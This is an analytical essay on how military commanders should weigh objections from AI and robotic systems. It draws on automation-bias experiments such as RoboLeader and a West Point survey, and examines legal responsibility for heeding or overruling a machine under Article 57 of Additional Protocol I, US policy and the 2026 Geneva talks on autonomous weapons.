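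Heeding an objection that is probably wrong can still be the better choice if missing a flaw is much worse than changing a plan needlessly. Suppose a needless change does 1 unit of harm and a missed flaw does 5. If an objection has a probability p of being right, ignoring it does 5p units of harm on average and heeding it does 1 − p. Heeding does less harm when p is above one-sixth, or about 17 per cent. Over the 1,000 plans, a commander who heeds every objection incurs 180 units of harm from needless changes and 100 from the 20 flaws that the unit missed, a total of 280. A commander who ignores every objection incurs 500.

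Now suppose the unit objects to 50 per cent of sound plans. It then makes 530 objections, of which the same 80 (15 per cent) are right. Heeding them all costs 550 and ignoring them all still costs 500, so ignoring them is the better policy. Somebody who looked only at the 80 sound objections might nevertheless accuse a commander who ignored them all of algorithm aversion.

Better planning by the staff has a similar effect. If only 4 per cent of plans are flawed, a unit with the original error rates will be right in 14 per cent of its objections. A careful staff therefore has more reason to ignore a given unit's objections than a careless one.

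Commanders can often check an objection before deciding whether to heed it. If a drone can look at the road at a cost of 0.2 and is always right, checking every objection lowers the total cost to 152 with the original unit and 206 with the one that raises more false alarms. Even a unit whose objections are usually wrong is worth having if somebody can check them at low cost. A commander who has no drone, or no time to send one, has to decide without knowing whether the objection is sound.

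### A convoy and its route planner

Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, report two US Army Research Laboratory experiments that came close to this situation. Participants guided a simulated convoy of a crewed vehicle, a ground robot and a drone along a planned route. When RoboLeader, a simulated software agent with scripted messages, had information about possible danger ahead, it proposed a detour, which amounts to an objection to the planned route.

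Each participant completed three missions of about half an hour, each with six proposals, four of them sound. Messages from headquarters contained what participants needed to recognise the two unsound ones, but these were mixed in with messages for other units, and participants also had to watch the vehicles' cameras for threats. The simulation paused once they had acknowledged a proposal, so they didn't have to rush the decision.

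Some participants received only the proposal, some also received the reason for it, and some received both the reason and the age of the information behind it (for example, one, four or six hours). Sixty people used a sparse map that showed dangers only on the planned route, and another 60 used a full map that also showed dangers on the proposed detour.

The table gives the average number of mistakes per person. The last column uses the weights from the earlier example, so each sound proposal rejected counts as five and each unsound proposal accepted counts as one.

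| Map and message | Unsound proposals accepted, out of 6 | Sound proposals rejected, out of 12 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse map, proposal only | 3.25 | 0.85 | 7.5 |
| Sparse map, with reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 6.6 |
| Sparse map, with reason and age | 2.65 | 0.75 | 6.4 |
| Full map, proposal only | 1.00 | 3.75 | 19.8 |
| Full map, with reason | 0.90 | 3.80 | 19.9 |
| Full map, with reason and age | 1.50 | 3.10 | 17.0 |

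With the sparse map, people who saw only the proposals accepted more than half of the unsound ones, while those who also saw the reasons accepted about a fifth. Eight people accepted all six unsound proposals, and six of those eight had received no reasons. Also showing people the age of the information undid most of the improvement from giving reasons. Wright and colleagues suspect that the age confused people because nobody had told them how to use it. *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Automation Bias* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2016) is an earlier account of the sparse-map experiment, so it isn't independent confirmation.

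With the full map, giving reasons made no significant difference. People accepted few unsound proposals even without reasons, but they also rejected about three in ten sound ones, compared with fewer than one in ten with the sparse map. The map may not be the only cause, since different people used each map and RoboLeader's explanations were longer with the full one. Still, a headquarters with more information of its own will have more grounds, including some bad ones, for overruling a unit.

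Human judgement looks worse in the cost column. Someone who accepted every proposal without thinking would have made six mistakes, all needless detours, for a cost of 6, and every group had a higher cost than that. RoboLeader was right two-thirds of the time, far more than the 17 per cent above which heeding it is better than ignoring it. With mistakes weighted this way, the complacency that worried the researchers was almost the best policy.

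If ignoring a sound proposal is as harmful as accepting an unsound one, however, every group did better than blind acceptance. The sparse-map group with reasons did better as long as the first mistake caused less than about 4.4 times as much harm as the second. With the full map, the limit was only about 1.3 to 1.5 times. There the detour could have dangers of its own, so an unsound proposal might also do more harm than a needless delay. An army can't tell whether its officers defer to machines too much until it has decided how bad each mistake is.

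With the sparse map, participants made the most correct decisions when RoboLeader gave reasons without the age of the information, but they also rated that version lowest for trust and usability. An army that relied on its officers' preferences would probably have bought a different version.

### The tone of an objection

RoboLeader's participants had not planned the route themselves, whereas a commander who receives an objection usually has a stake in the plan. Such a commander hears an objection as criticism, so its tone may affect whether the commander listens.

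In *Effects Of Agent Transparency And Communication Framing On Human-Agent Teaming*, Wohleber, Stowers and colleagues (2017) studied the tone of messages from IMPACT, research software that helps one person plan missions for several unmanned vehicles. The vehicles themselves raised no objections. Critical messages improved people's opinion of the software and their trust in it, regardless of how much the software revealed about its inner workings.

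More trust in criticism helps when the criticism is sound, but it does harm if people also become more willing to give in to unsound criticism. To find out which happens, an army has to count sound and unsound objections separately, as Wright and colleagues did.

The tone mattered most when the software showed little of its reasoning. This is a reason for caution, because an unsound objection can sound just as critical as a sound one, and people who can't examine the reasons have little besides tone to judge it by. The experiment is evidence against softening a unit's objections to spare an officer's feelings, but people who trust a machine more don't necessarily make better decisions with its help.

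### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 young people from nine countries who had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to look at the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail and decide whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right. Advice that contradicts a person's first answer works much like an objection, although this was a survey and the advice was scripted.

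In the easier rounds with advice from an AI, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9 per cent. These percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and knowledge of AI, they estimated that cadets followed the advice about 8 per cent of the time and the public about 18 per cent.

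The researchers suggest that military training and education about AI may explain the gap, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets were also much better at recognising the aircraft, getting 77 per cent right in the practice rounds. The public got 52 per cent, hardly better than guessing between two answers, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The adjusted estimate accounts for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The public also took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar.

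The figures for algorithm aversion are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent, and conclude that whatever protects cadets from automation bias doesn't make them readier to accept good advice. However, they counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer, so a cadet who was right from the start, and whose adviser agreed, was not counted as following the advice.

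The analysis by Kahn and colleagues appears to include many trials in which the AI adviser agreed with the cadet. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine versions of a round came with AI advice, which makes about 524 trials with advice. Kahn and colleagues analysed 516, so they can't have excluded many. Cadets could therefore have rejected good advice that contradicted them much less than 44 per cent of the time. Kahn and colleagues also point out that their measure can't separate distrust of the adviser from confidence in one's own answer.

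The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that it was still in testing. This description made little difference to the public. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made no significant difference to the cadets.

Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response to testing as a sign of well-calibrated trust. That response would be sensible in an army whose test reports are honest. In the survey, though, advice from the adviser described as well tested was no more likely to be right, so the cadets were responding to a description unrelated to accuracy. A manufacturer could get the same response by describing a poor system as well tested.

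The survey also couldn't test what happens when a machine raises no objection. In the earlier example, the unit doesn't object to 740 of the 1,000 plans, and 20 of these are flawed. If the staff catches 60 per cent of flaws on its own and its mistakes are independent of the unit's, it will find 12 of the 20. If the staff stops checking because it takes the lack of an objection as approval, all 20 will go ahead. Researchers also class this reliance on the unit as automation bias, and a commander who judges every objection correctly may still be prone to it.

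### What students and cadets can show about commanders

Experiments with students are most useful for comparing ways of presenting an objection. If reasons help busy students recognise unsound proposals, there is a fair chance they will help busy officers too, since both have limited attention and memory. In the full-map experiment, people with a larger working memory accepted slightly fewer unsound proposals, and officers presumably have less to spare after two nights without sleep.

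The error rates themselves don't carry over to commanders. Most of Wright and colleagues' participants were students, with an average age of about 21, who took part for $15 an hour or course credit. Across the two experiments, the researchers sent home five people who fell asleep during their sessions. A commander has years of experience in judging reports, a staff to consult, and lives at stake, all of which could improve judgement. But rank and experience could also make a commander too confident to listen.

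Cadets are closer to commanders, since they will soon be officers and have had some military training. But they have not yet commanded anyone in combat, and the aircraft task took seconds and had a verifiable answer, unlike judging whether a supply route will survive the night. Kahn and colleagues want similar experiments with sergeants, officers from other services, and mid- and late-career officers.

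Lushenko and Sparrow's 2024 survey measured the attitudes of American cadets, who preferred teams in which humans direct the machines. Kahn and colleagues cite it, along with a related study by Lushenko, as evidence that military people trust AI in theory but keep a "conservative understanding of the appropriate use and oversight of AI". But someone who wouldn't want to take orders from a machine may still welcome a warning from one. In the aircraft task, cadets took advice from an AI about as readily as from a person. The survey is therefore better evidence of how soldiers would react to a machine in charge than of how they would treat its objections.

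All these experiments also used short, scripted messages, whereas a current language model can argue for an objection at length and answer questions about it. That could make sound or unsound objections more convincing, and neither RoboLeader nor the West Point survey can show which effect would be greater.

### Warnings that turned out to be right

In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement. There are many similar stories of commanders rejecting human warnings. For example, before the Allied landings at Arnhem in 1944, the British intelligence officer Brian Urquhart warned of German tanks nearby, but his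 superiors went ahead with the landings.

Such cases prove that people sometimes reject correct information, with terrible results. They can't show how often warnings are right, because people look for ignored warnings after disasters. If a commander ignored all 260 objections in the earlier example, historians would study the 80 that preceded failures and overlook the other 180, because nobody investigates a supply run that arrived on time. The history books would then contain only correct objections, even though just 31 per cent of the 260 were correct.

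A warning before a disaster is also weak evidence that the warner could foresee it. A unit that objected to half of all plans at random would have warned of about half of all disasters. After each of those, investigators could produce a timestamped warning, and the commander would look reckless for having ignored it. Investigators would need the unit's other messages to discover that its objections were random.

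Hindsight can also make a warning seem clearer than it was. The Aegis system's identification was one item among many for a crew that believed it was under attack, and it was not an objection to the order to fire. The message "this order targets a civilian aircraft" might have been harder to overlook. But a system that sent such messages would also send some about hostile aircraft, and after several false warnings the crew might have overlooked a correct one too.

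### Stating how uncertain an objection is

If a unit attached a probability to each objection, the commander could decide case by case instead of heeding or ignoring them all. Suppose 60 of the 260 objections are about battery charge and 54 of those are right, while the other 200 are about obstacles and 26 of those are right. The overall rate is still 31 per cent, but a battery objection is right 90 per cent of the time and an obstacle objection only 13 per cent. Heeding only the battery objections lowers the total loss from 280 to 236. If the commander also sends the drone to check the obstacle reports, which adds 0.2 per check, the total falls to 146.

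The probability given with an objection has to be the chance that the plan will fail. If the software calculates a 95 per cent probability that its lidar detected something solid, the chance that the route will fail may be much lower, because the lidar could have detected smoke or a vehicle that has since driven off. A staff that reads the 95 per cent as the chance of failure will accept too many unsound objections.

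The confusion over the age of RoboLeader's information suggests that messages should also state what an uncertain fact implies. An officer told only "Wall recorded five hours ago" has to guess how quickly walls disappear. Adding "about seven in ten such obstacles are still there" would give the officer a probability to act on. Nobody has tested whether this wording would have fixed the third version of RoboLeader's messages, but the experiment would be easy to run.

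Officers also need a reason to believe the stated probabilities. Because the cadets responded to a description of testing alone, these probabilities are likely to affect decisions whether or not they are accurate. An army should check that objections given a 30 per cent chance of being right are right about 30 per cent of the time. It should do this in training and with its own data, because a manufacturer that wants commanders to heed its vehicles' objections has an incentive to overstate the probabilities.

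### Requiring a reply

An army could also require the officer to reply briefly to every objection. The officer might answer that engineers have cleared the wall, that a drone is checking, or that the platoon needs the ammunition badly enough to take the risk. The unit wouldn't have to wait for the reply.

Having to reply in writing makes it harder for an officer to ignore an objection. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research in which people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the results are the same. Leaving a plan unchanged can feel like inaction, but it becomes a decision once the officer has to write "proceed by the main road". The reply may also be used later as legal evidence.

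Requiring commanders to give reasons has some indirect support. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Romeo and Conti which suggests that the best protection against automation bias is to make people engage critically with a machine's output and verify it independently. Participants in the RoboLeader experiments were asked about the reasoning behind their choices, but only to measure how well they understood the situation. Neither those experiments nor the West Point survey compared people who had to give reasons with people who didn't, so the effect on commanders is a guess.

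A rule that requires officers to justify overruling the unit, but not accepting its objections, could easily lead them to accept too many. Accepting takes less work, so a tired officer will do it more often. The army should therefore ask for a reason in both cases. An officer who changes the plan might have to name the flaw and give the evidence for it.

Replying to objections also takes time. If 40 vehicles receive five orders each in a night and object to 26 per cent of them, the staff has 52 objections to answer. At two minutes each, that takes an hour and 44 minutes. If the vehicles objected to half of all sound plans, there would be 106 objections, and answering them would take more than three and a half hours. Officers would soon start answering every objection with "noted". It would be better to require a written reply only when an objection's probability and stakes are high enough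 that heeding it might be worthwhile, and to let the staff read the rest in a list.

### A running record of each unit's accuracy

The commander in the first example needs to know whether the unit is right 31 per cent of the time or 15 per cent. Memory is a poor guide because one disaster or embarrassing false alarm can outweigh dozens of ordinary nights. With a running record, the commander could count how often the unit was right.

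A unit's record of objections takes a while to become useful. If a unit is right in 31 per cent of its first 20 objections, the usual margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way, so its true rate could easily be below the 17 per cent at which heeding its objections becomes worthwhile. After 50 objections at the same success rate, the margin is about 13 points, which puts the lower end at 18 per cent. A unit that objects to 26 per cent of plans would need to review about 190 plans to make 50 objections. Vehicles with the same software and sensors could pool their records, but the pooled record shouldn't be used to judge objections from a vehicle with a scratched lidar.

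The count can also be badly wrong if commanders record only what happened after they overruled an objection. When a commander heeds an objection and sends the robot by another road, nobody finds out whether the first road was blocked. The unit will therefore look worse the better the commander is at picking out sound objections. Suppose the commander heeds 60 of the 80 sound objections and 60 of the 180 unsound ones. Of the 140 overruled objections, 20 were right. The record then shows a success rate of 14 per cent, which seems to justify ignoring a unit whose objections are right 31 per cent of the time.

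To find out whether the objections commanders heeded were sound, the army should check a random sample of them afterwards, for instance by flying a drone over the road the robot avoided. It should also sample plans that drew no objection, or the record won't include the flaws the unit missed. A supply run may succeed despite a flawed plan because the enemy wasn't watching the road, so somebody has to judge whether the plan was flawed, preferably without knowing how the mission ended.

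If a unit has been right in 49 of its last 50 objections, the staff may not question its next mistake. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people make more automation-bias errors with a machine that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Trainers could insert a few false objections into exercises to see whether the staff still checks. They would have to mark these as planted afterwards and leave them out of the unit's record.

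The record also becomes much less useful when the manufacturer changes the software. An update that improves wall detection may double the vehicle's objections to smoke, and the staff would be relying on a count from the old version. Running both versions on the same stored sensor data before the new one is fielded would show how many objections had changed and give the staff a provisional count.

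## Who is responsible when a commander overrules a machine

A record of which objections a commander overruled could become evidence in court. The strictest legal duties concern attacks, so suppose that a staff plans to strike a warehouse that it believes holds enemy ammunition, and that a platoon will advance past it at dawn. The decision could go wrong in three ways:

- Planning software proposes the warehouse as a target and the commander agrees. Families are sheltering inside, and thirty civilians die.
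- The staff picks the warehouse itself. A reconnaissance robot objects, because its thermal camera recorded about forty people going in at 11 p.m., some of them the size of children. The commander overrules the objection, and thirty civilians die.
- The robot makes the same objection and the commander calls off the strike. The camera had in fact recorded soldiers, some of them crouching. The enemy uses the ammunition, and the platoon's attack fails.

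All three cases are hypothetical, and there seems to be no court ruling on a real one. What follows applies existing law to them.

### The duty to take precautions

The central rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It binds "those who plan or decide upon an attack", so it covers the staff officers who design a strike as well as the commander who approves it. Among other things, they must:

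1. do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one;
2. choose weapons and methods that avoid civilian harm or keep it to a minimum;
3. give up the attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage;
4. cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. A commander with ninety seconds to decide therefore has to do less than one with a day. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

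Most of this doesn't apply to the supply robot. Driving ammunition down a road isn't an attack, so the staff has only the article's general duty to take constant care to spare civilians.

A breach of Article 57 is also not necessarily a war crime. A state can breach the article through carelessness and owe compensation, but to convict an individual, a court normally has to find intent or knowledge. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to launch an attack knowing that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive. An honest mistake, even a careless one, doesn't meet that test.

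### Following a plan that kills civilians

In the first case, the commander can't avoid responsibility by saying that the software chose the target. Article 57 gives the duty to verify targets to "those who plan" an attack, which legally means people, not software. The dispute is over how much a commander must verify when a machine has already done most of the analysis.

An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, describes how little time a commander may have. At 2:47 a.m., a coalition partner's model recommends a target with a confidence score of 0.94. The partner's analysts have spent sixteen hours on it, but the commander has never met them and can't fully audit the model. The commander has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal officer has thirty seconds to advise. The strike goes well, but only because the commander improvises a sound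 procedure that published Australian doctrine doesn't contain.

The usual legal test still applies: what would a reasonable commander have done with the information available? Having only ninety seconds limits what that commander could do at the end, but it is a weaker excuse for the sixteen hours before, when the people planning the attack had the same duty and more time. An army that expects such short decisions can arrange the checks in advance. One of the article's suggestions is a script for the legal officer, starting with the question of whether evidence independent of the AI shows that the target is lawful.

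Well-tested software can reasonably be treated as a form of verification if it has a good record on similar targets, since human analysts make mistakes too. But a confidence score of 0.94 is not such a record, because it comes from the same model and data as the recommendation.

Under Articles 86 and 87 of the protocol, superiors must also act to prevent breaches by the people they command. This duty, called command responsibility, could apply to a general who learns that subordinates approve machine-made target lists almost without reading them. Israeli personnel reportedly spent about twenty seconds on each recommendation from Lavender, a system used in Gaza. The Israeli military rejects the reporting behind such claims as baseless and describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. The Cove points out that an army needs a written approval procedure whichever account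 is right.

### Whether anyone is left to answer

Critics of autonomous weapons often warn of a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes a wrongful death and no person can fairly be blamed for it. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) reports that the UN human rights office raised concerns about accountability before this year's talks in Geneva. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons did not adequately address such concerns.

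The usual reply is that people made every decision that led to the strike, from buying the software and loading the maps to approving the target. American targeting doctrine takes this view, as does the Australian doctrine that Hepworth and colleagues quote. The Australian doctrine divides command into three things a commander has (responsibility, authority and accountability) and two things a commander does (deciding and leading). Software can take over part of the deciding, but on this view the commander still has the first three.

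Both sides are partly right, because people always take part in the decisions that lead to a strike, but it is possible that none of them is guilty. Suppose an engineer set the threshold for "military storage" slightly too low, a data officer loaded a week-old map, and the commander approved the target after a hurried but normal check. These people are easy to name, but none of them knew there were families in the warehouse, and perhaps none was careless enough to punish.

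Small mistakes by human staffs can also add up to harm for which no individual is guilty. Even then, under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a state is responsible for what members of its armed forces do and may have to pay compensation. The gap is therefore mainly in personal blame. Machine planning can widen it because it adds people whom a military court can hardly reach, such as a company's engineers, and because a fault in a trained model may be impossible to trace to any of them.

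An army can narrow the gap in responsibility by naming one officer who must approve each machine-made plan. This works only if that officer has enough time and evidence to reject a plan. Otherwise, the army has someone to blame, but the plan is no safer.

### Overruling a warning that was right

In the second case, the commander had been told about the people in the warehouse. Article 57 requires a commander to make all feasible checks, though not to believe every report, and a specific report of forty people is a strong reason to check again. If a drone could have looked in ten minutes and the strike could have waited, overruling the robot without looking was probably a breach. If the enemy was already loading the ammunition onto trucks and no drone was free, it may not have been.

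Criminal guilt is harder to establish. A commander who read the warning and honestly disbelieved it, even for poor reasons, did not know that the civilian harm would be excessive. One who wrote "probably families, proceed anyway" is much more likely to be convicted.

The often-cited test of what a commander "knew or should have known" comes from command responsibility, which concerns superiors who failed to stop other people's crimes. It would apply to a brigade commander whose subordinate ordered an unlawful strike on the warehouse, but not to the subordinate, whom a court would judge for giving the order. It also doesn't fit a case where a robot attacks the wrong building, because a machine can't commit a crime. Whether a court would extend the rule to machines by analogy is unsettled.

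A logged warning could matter a great deal for that brigade commander, because the protocol's test is whether superiors had information that should have enabled them to conclude that a breach was coming. In the 2001 Čelebići appeal, judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that such information only had to be available to the superior, who need not have read it. A prosecutor could argue that a warning in the headquarters system meets this standard as soon as it arrives.

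The defence would answer that a commander does not have notice of a risk just because a system holds a message about it. A headquarters may receive dozens of objections in a night, most of them wrong. If every objection counted as knowledge, commanders would be treated as having foreseen every disaster, along with many that never happened. The tribunal's judgment in the Galić case (2003) gives this argument some support. To decide whether an attacker should have expected excessive casualties, the judges asked what a reasonably well-informed person would have expected after making reasonable use of the available information, and reasonable use can include setting aside a source that is nearly always wrong.

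The log therefore proves that the information existed, but a court would still have to decide how a reasonable commander would have judged it. That depends on how often the robot's warnings have been right and how hard they are to check. If its warnings about civilians are right 31 per cent of the time, no reasonable commander would ignore one when a drone is available to check it. The answer is less clear if they are right once in 200 times.

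A log can also help the commander. In 1948, an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of criminally devastating northern Norway. The destruction had not been militarily necessary, but the judges accepted that he had honestly believed it was, and they judged his decision by how the situation had appeared to him at the time. A complete log would record what the commander saw, including any false alarms that led the commander to doubt a true one.

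Responsibility also depends on who receives the warning. If a junior officer filters the objections and never forwards this one, that strengthens the commander's defence and weakens the junior officer's. Switching the objections off would be a poor defence for anyone, since Article 57 requires active efforts to verify a target. Pretrial judges at the International Criminal Court have also read "should have known" as a duty to seek information. Still, an army worried about lawsuits might prefer to buy robots that can't object, because they leave no embarrassing record.

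### Yielding to a warning that was wrong

The third commander runs little legal risk under the law of war, which never obliges anyone to attack. Article 57 requires a commander to call off a strike when a report of civilians is credible. Calling off the strike does not breach the article even if the report was false.

National military law may be less forgiving. American officers can face charges for dereliction of duty, which includes neglecting a duty through carelessness. If the commander could easily have checked the report and didn't, a superior might relieve or discipline them for losing the battle. But it would be hard to prosecute an officer for heeding a specific warning about children. People still disagree about whether accepting a machine's judgement without thinking is a failure of command, even when it leads to caution.

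If a commander heeds a machine's mistaken warning and leaves the enemy with its ammunition, the platoon suffers, and civilians may too if the enemy fires that ammunition at a town the next day. Yet the legal risk falls almost entirely on commanders who overrule a warning, so those who want to protect themselves have a reason to obey it.

### Accepting liability for an override

Slavkovik and colleagues would make that imbalance explicit by requiring users who override a refusal to accept liability. Users would also have to show that they have the authority to override it and, if the machine's objection is legal or ethical, go through a structured dialogue with it first. The design has a sensible aim, which is to stop people from overriding a refusal without considering the consequences.

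In an army, a commander who presses a button to accept responsibility for overruling a machine can't shift much legal liability by doing so. Criminal guilt depends on what people did and knew, so the commander's consent doesn't clear a manufacturer that hid a fault. The commander also can't accept a civilian's claim for damages on the state's behalf unless the state has granted that power. Pressing the button would mainly create evidence that the commander saw the machine's warning and went ahead.

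The evidence could still change behaviour. In the earlier example, a missed flaw did 5 units of harm and a needless change of plan did 1, so the commander should heed an objection with more than a one in six chance of being right. Suppose the commander also fears prosecution or a ruined career, and counts that as 20 more units of harm whenever an overruled objection turns out to be right. The threshold then falls to one in 26, or about 4 per cent. This commander would change the plan in response to an objection with a 10 per cent chance of being right. On average, that does 0.9 units of harm to the mission, compared with 0.5 for going ahead.

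Some of this caution is welcome when the objection concerns civilians, whose deaths may deserve a weight much greater than five, but it is only a loss when the objection is about a wall on a supply route. Neither the RoboLeader experiments nor the West Point survey exposed anyone to legal risk, so it is unknown how far commanders would defer to protect themselves.

Deferring to a machine's objection protects an officer less if officers must give reasons for heeding objections as well as for overruling them. The Cove suggests two other procedures that could help, neither of which requires one officer to take on all the risk. Under the first, staff flag a recommendation if its data are suspect, which doesn't stop the strike but does require more documentation and may trigger a review. Under the second, a riskier strike needs a second officer's approval, with a fixed limit on the delay.

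Logging a machine's objections also resembles recording a staff officer's dissent. But an officer who insists on putting a disagreement in writing may damage their career, so most will do it only when they feel strongly, which makes a written dissent a useful signal. A machine faces no such risk, however often it objects, so a court that gave its objections the same weight as an officer's would overrate them.

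### American rules on planning and firing

The main American policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last reissued in January 2023. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Pentagon's summary, people who authorise, direct or operate such weapons must also do so with appropriate care and in line with the law of war.

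The directive covers firing far more than planning. It excludes unarmed platforms such as the supply robot, and it doesn't govern planning software that is not part of a weapon system, even if the software picked the warehouse. An officer who uses such software to design a strike has duties under Article 57 but hardly any under the directive.

One of its rules is relevant to units that plan their own part in an operation. A weapon that can't complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must end the engagement or get more input from an operator. The evacuation vehicle exceeded its limit when the radio failed, and an armed version that did the same would be hard to reconcile with this rule.

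The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline passed by the end of September, but as far as public reports show, the 2023 version is still the latest. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in July, Tan (2026) favoured an update over a complete rewrite.

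The memorandum requires the new version to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command", which leaves little room for machines that refuse orders. It also forbids companies from keeping the ability to block the use of a system that troops depend on. A refusal that a manufacturer built in without the government's approval might violate this rule, but an objection that leaves the decision to a commander would not. The memorandum holds commanders accountable, but the passage that does so is about privacy, civil liberties and political bias, and doesn't establish who is responsible for a bad plan.

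Targeting doctrine is closer to planning because it sets out how American forces decide what to strike. The Pentagon approved a new version in April 2026 but did not publish it. Bloomberg reviewed the text, and NDTV carried its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Under the doctrine, commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing, whatever automated tools they use. But it also foresees AI that starts actions while people monitor it, and suggests that the speed of war may require fully autonomous systems. It calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them.

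These two ideas are hard to reconcile. A commander who approves each action can refuse a bad one, whereas a commander who monitors has to notice it in time and stop it. If the software starts an action every ten seconds and a proper check takes a minute, one commander can check only one action in six but would be answerable for all of them. Some targeting experts cited by Bloomberg hope that more automation will prevent mistakes, for instance by comparing targets with public maps and flagging anomalies for a person to review. Such a flag would be a machine objection of the kind in the second case.

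### The talks in Geneva

International talks have concentrated on firing too, because they concern weapons that select their own targets. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers and has 128 member states. According to Hepworth and colleagues, the expert group leading the talks has replaced "meaningful human control" with "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to The Cove, 42 states still argued for the older phrase in September 2025.

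The convention's review conference met from November 16, 2026, and ended early on November 21. The experts had already agreed on elements of a possible agreement, but not on whether it would be binding. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a new measure.

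The conference gave the expert group two years to develop an agreement and recommend its legal form. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu calling this a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty at once. The conference president told reporters that states would decide at the end whether the text would be binding, non-binding or a mixture, according to Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı*.

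Even a binding agreement might not cover the three cases. If software proposes the warehouse, a commander approves it and a pilot drops the bomb, no weapon has selected its own target. The phrase "context-appropriate human judgement" could be extended to planning, but only if the experts choose to address the hours before an attack as well as the moment of firing. For now, the rule that most clearly covers those hours is Article 57, which does not address how much a planner may rely on a machine.
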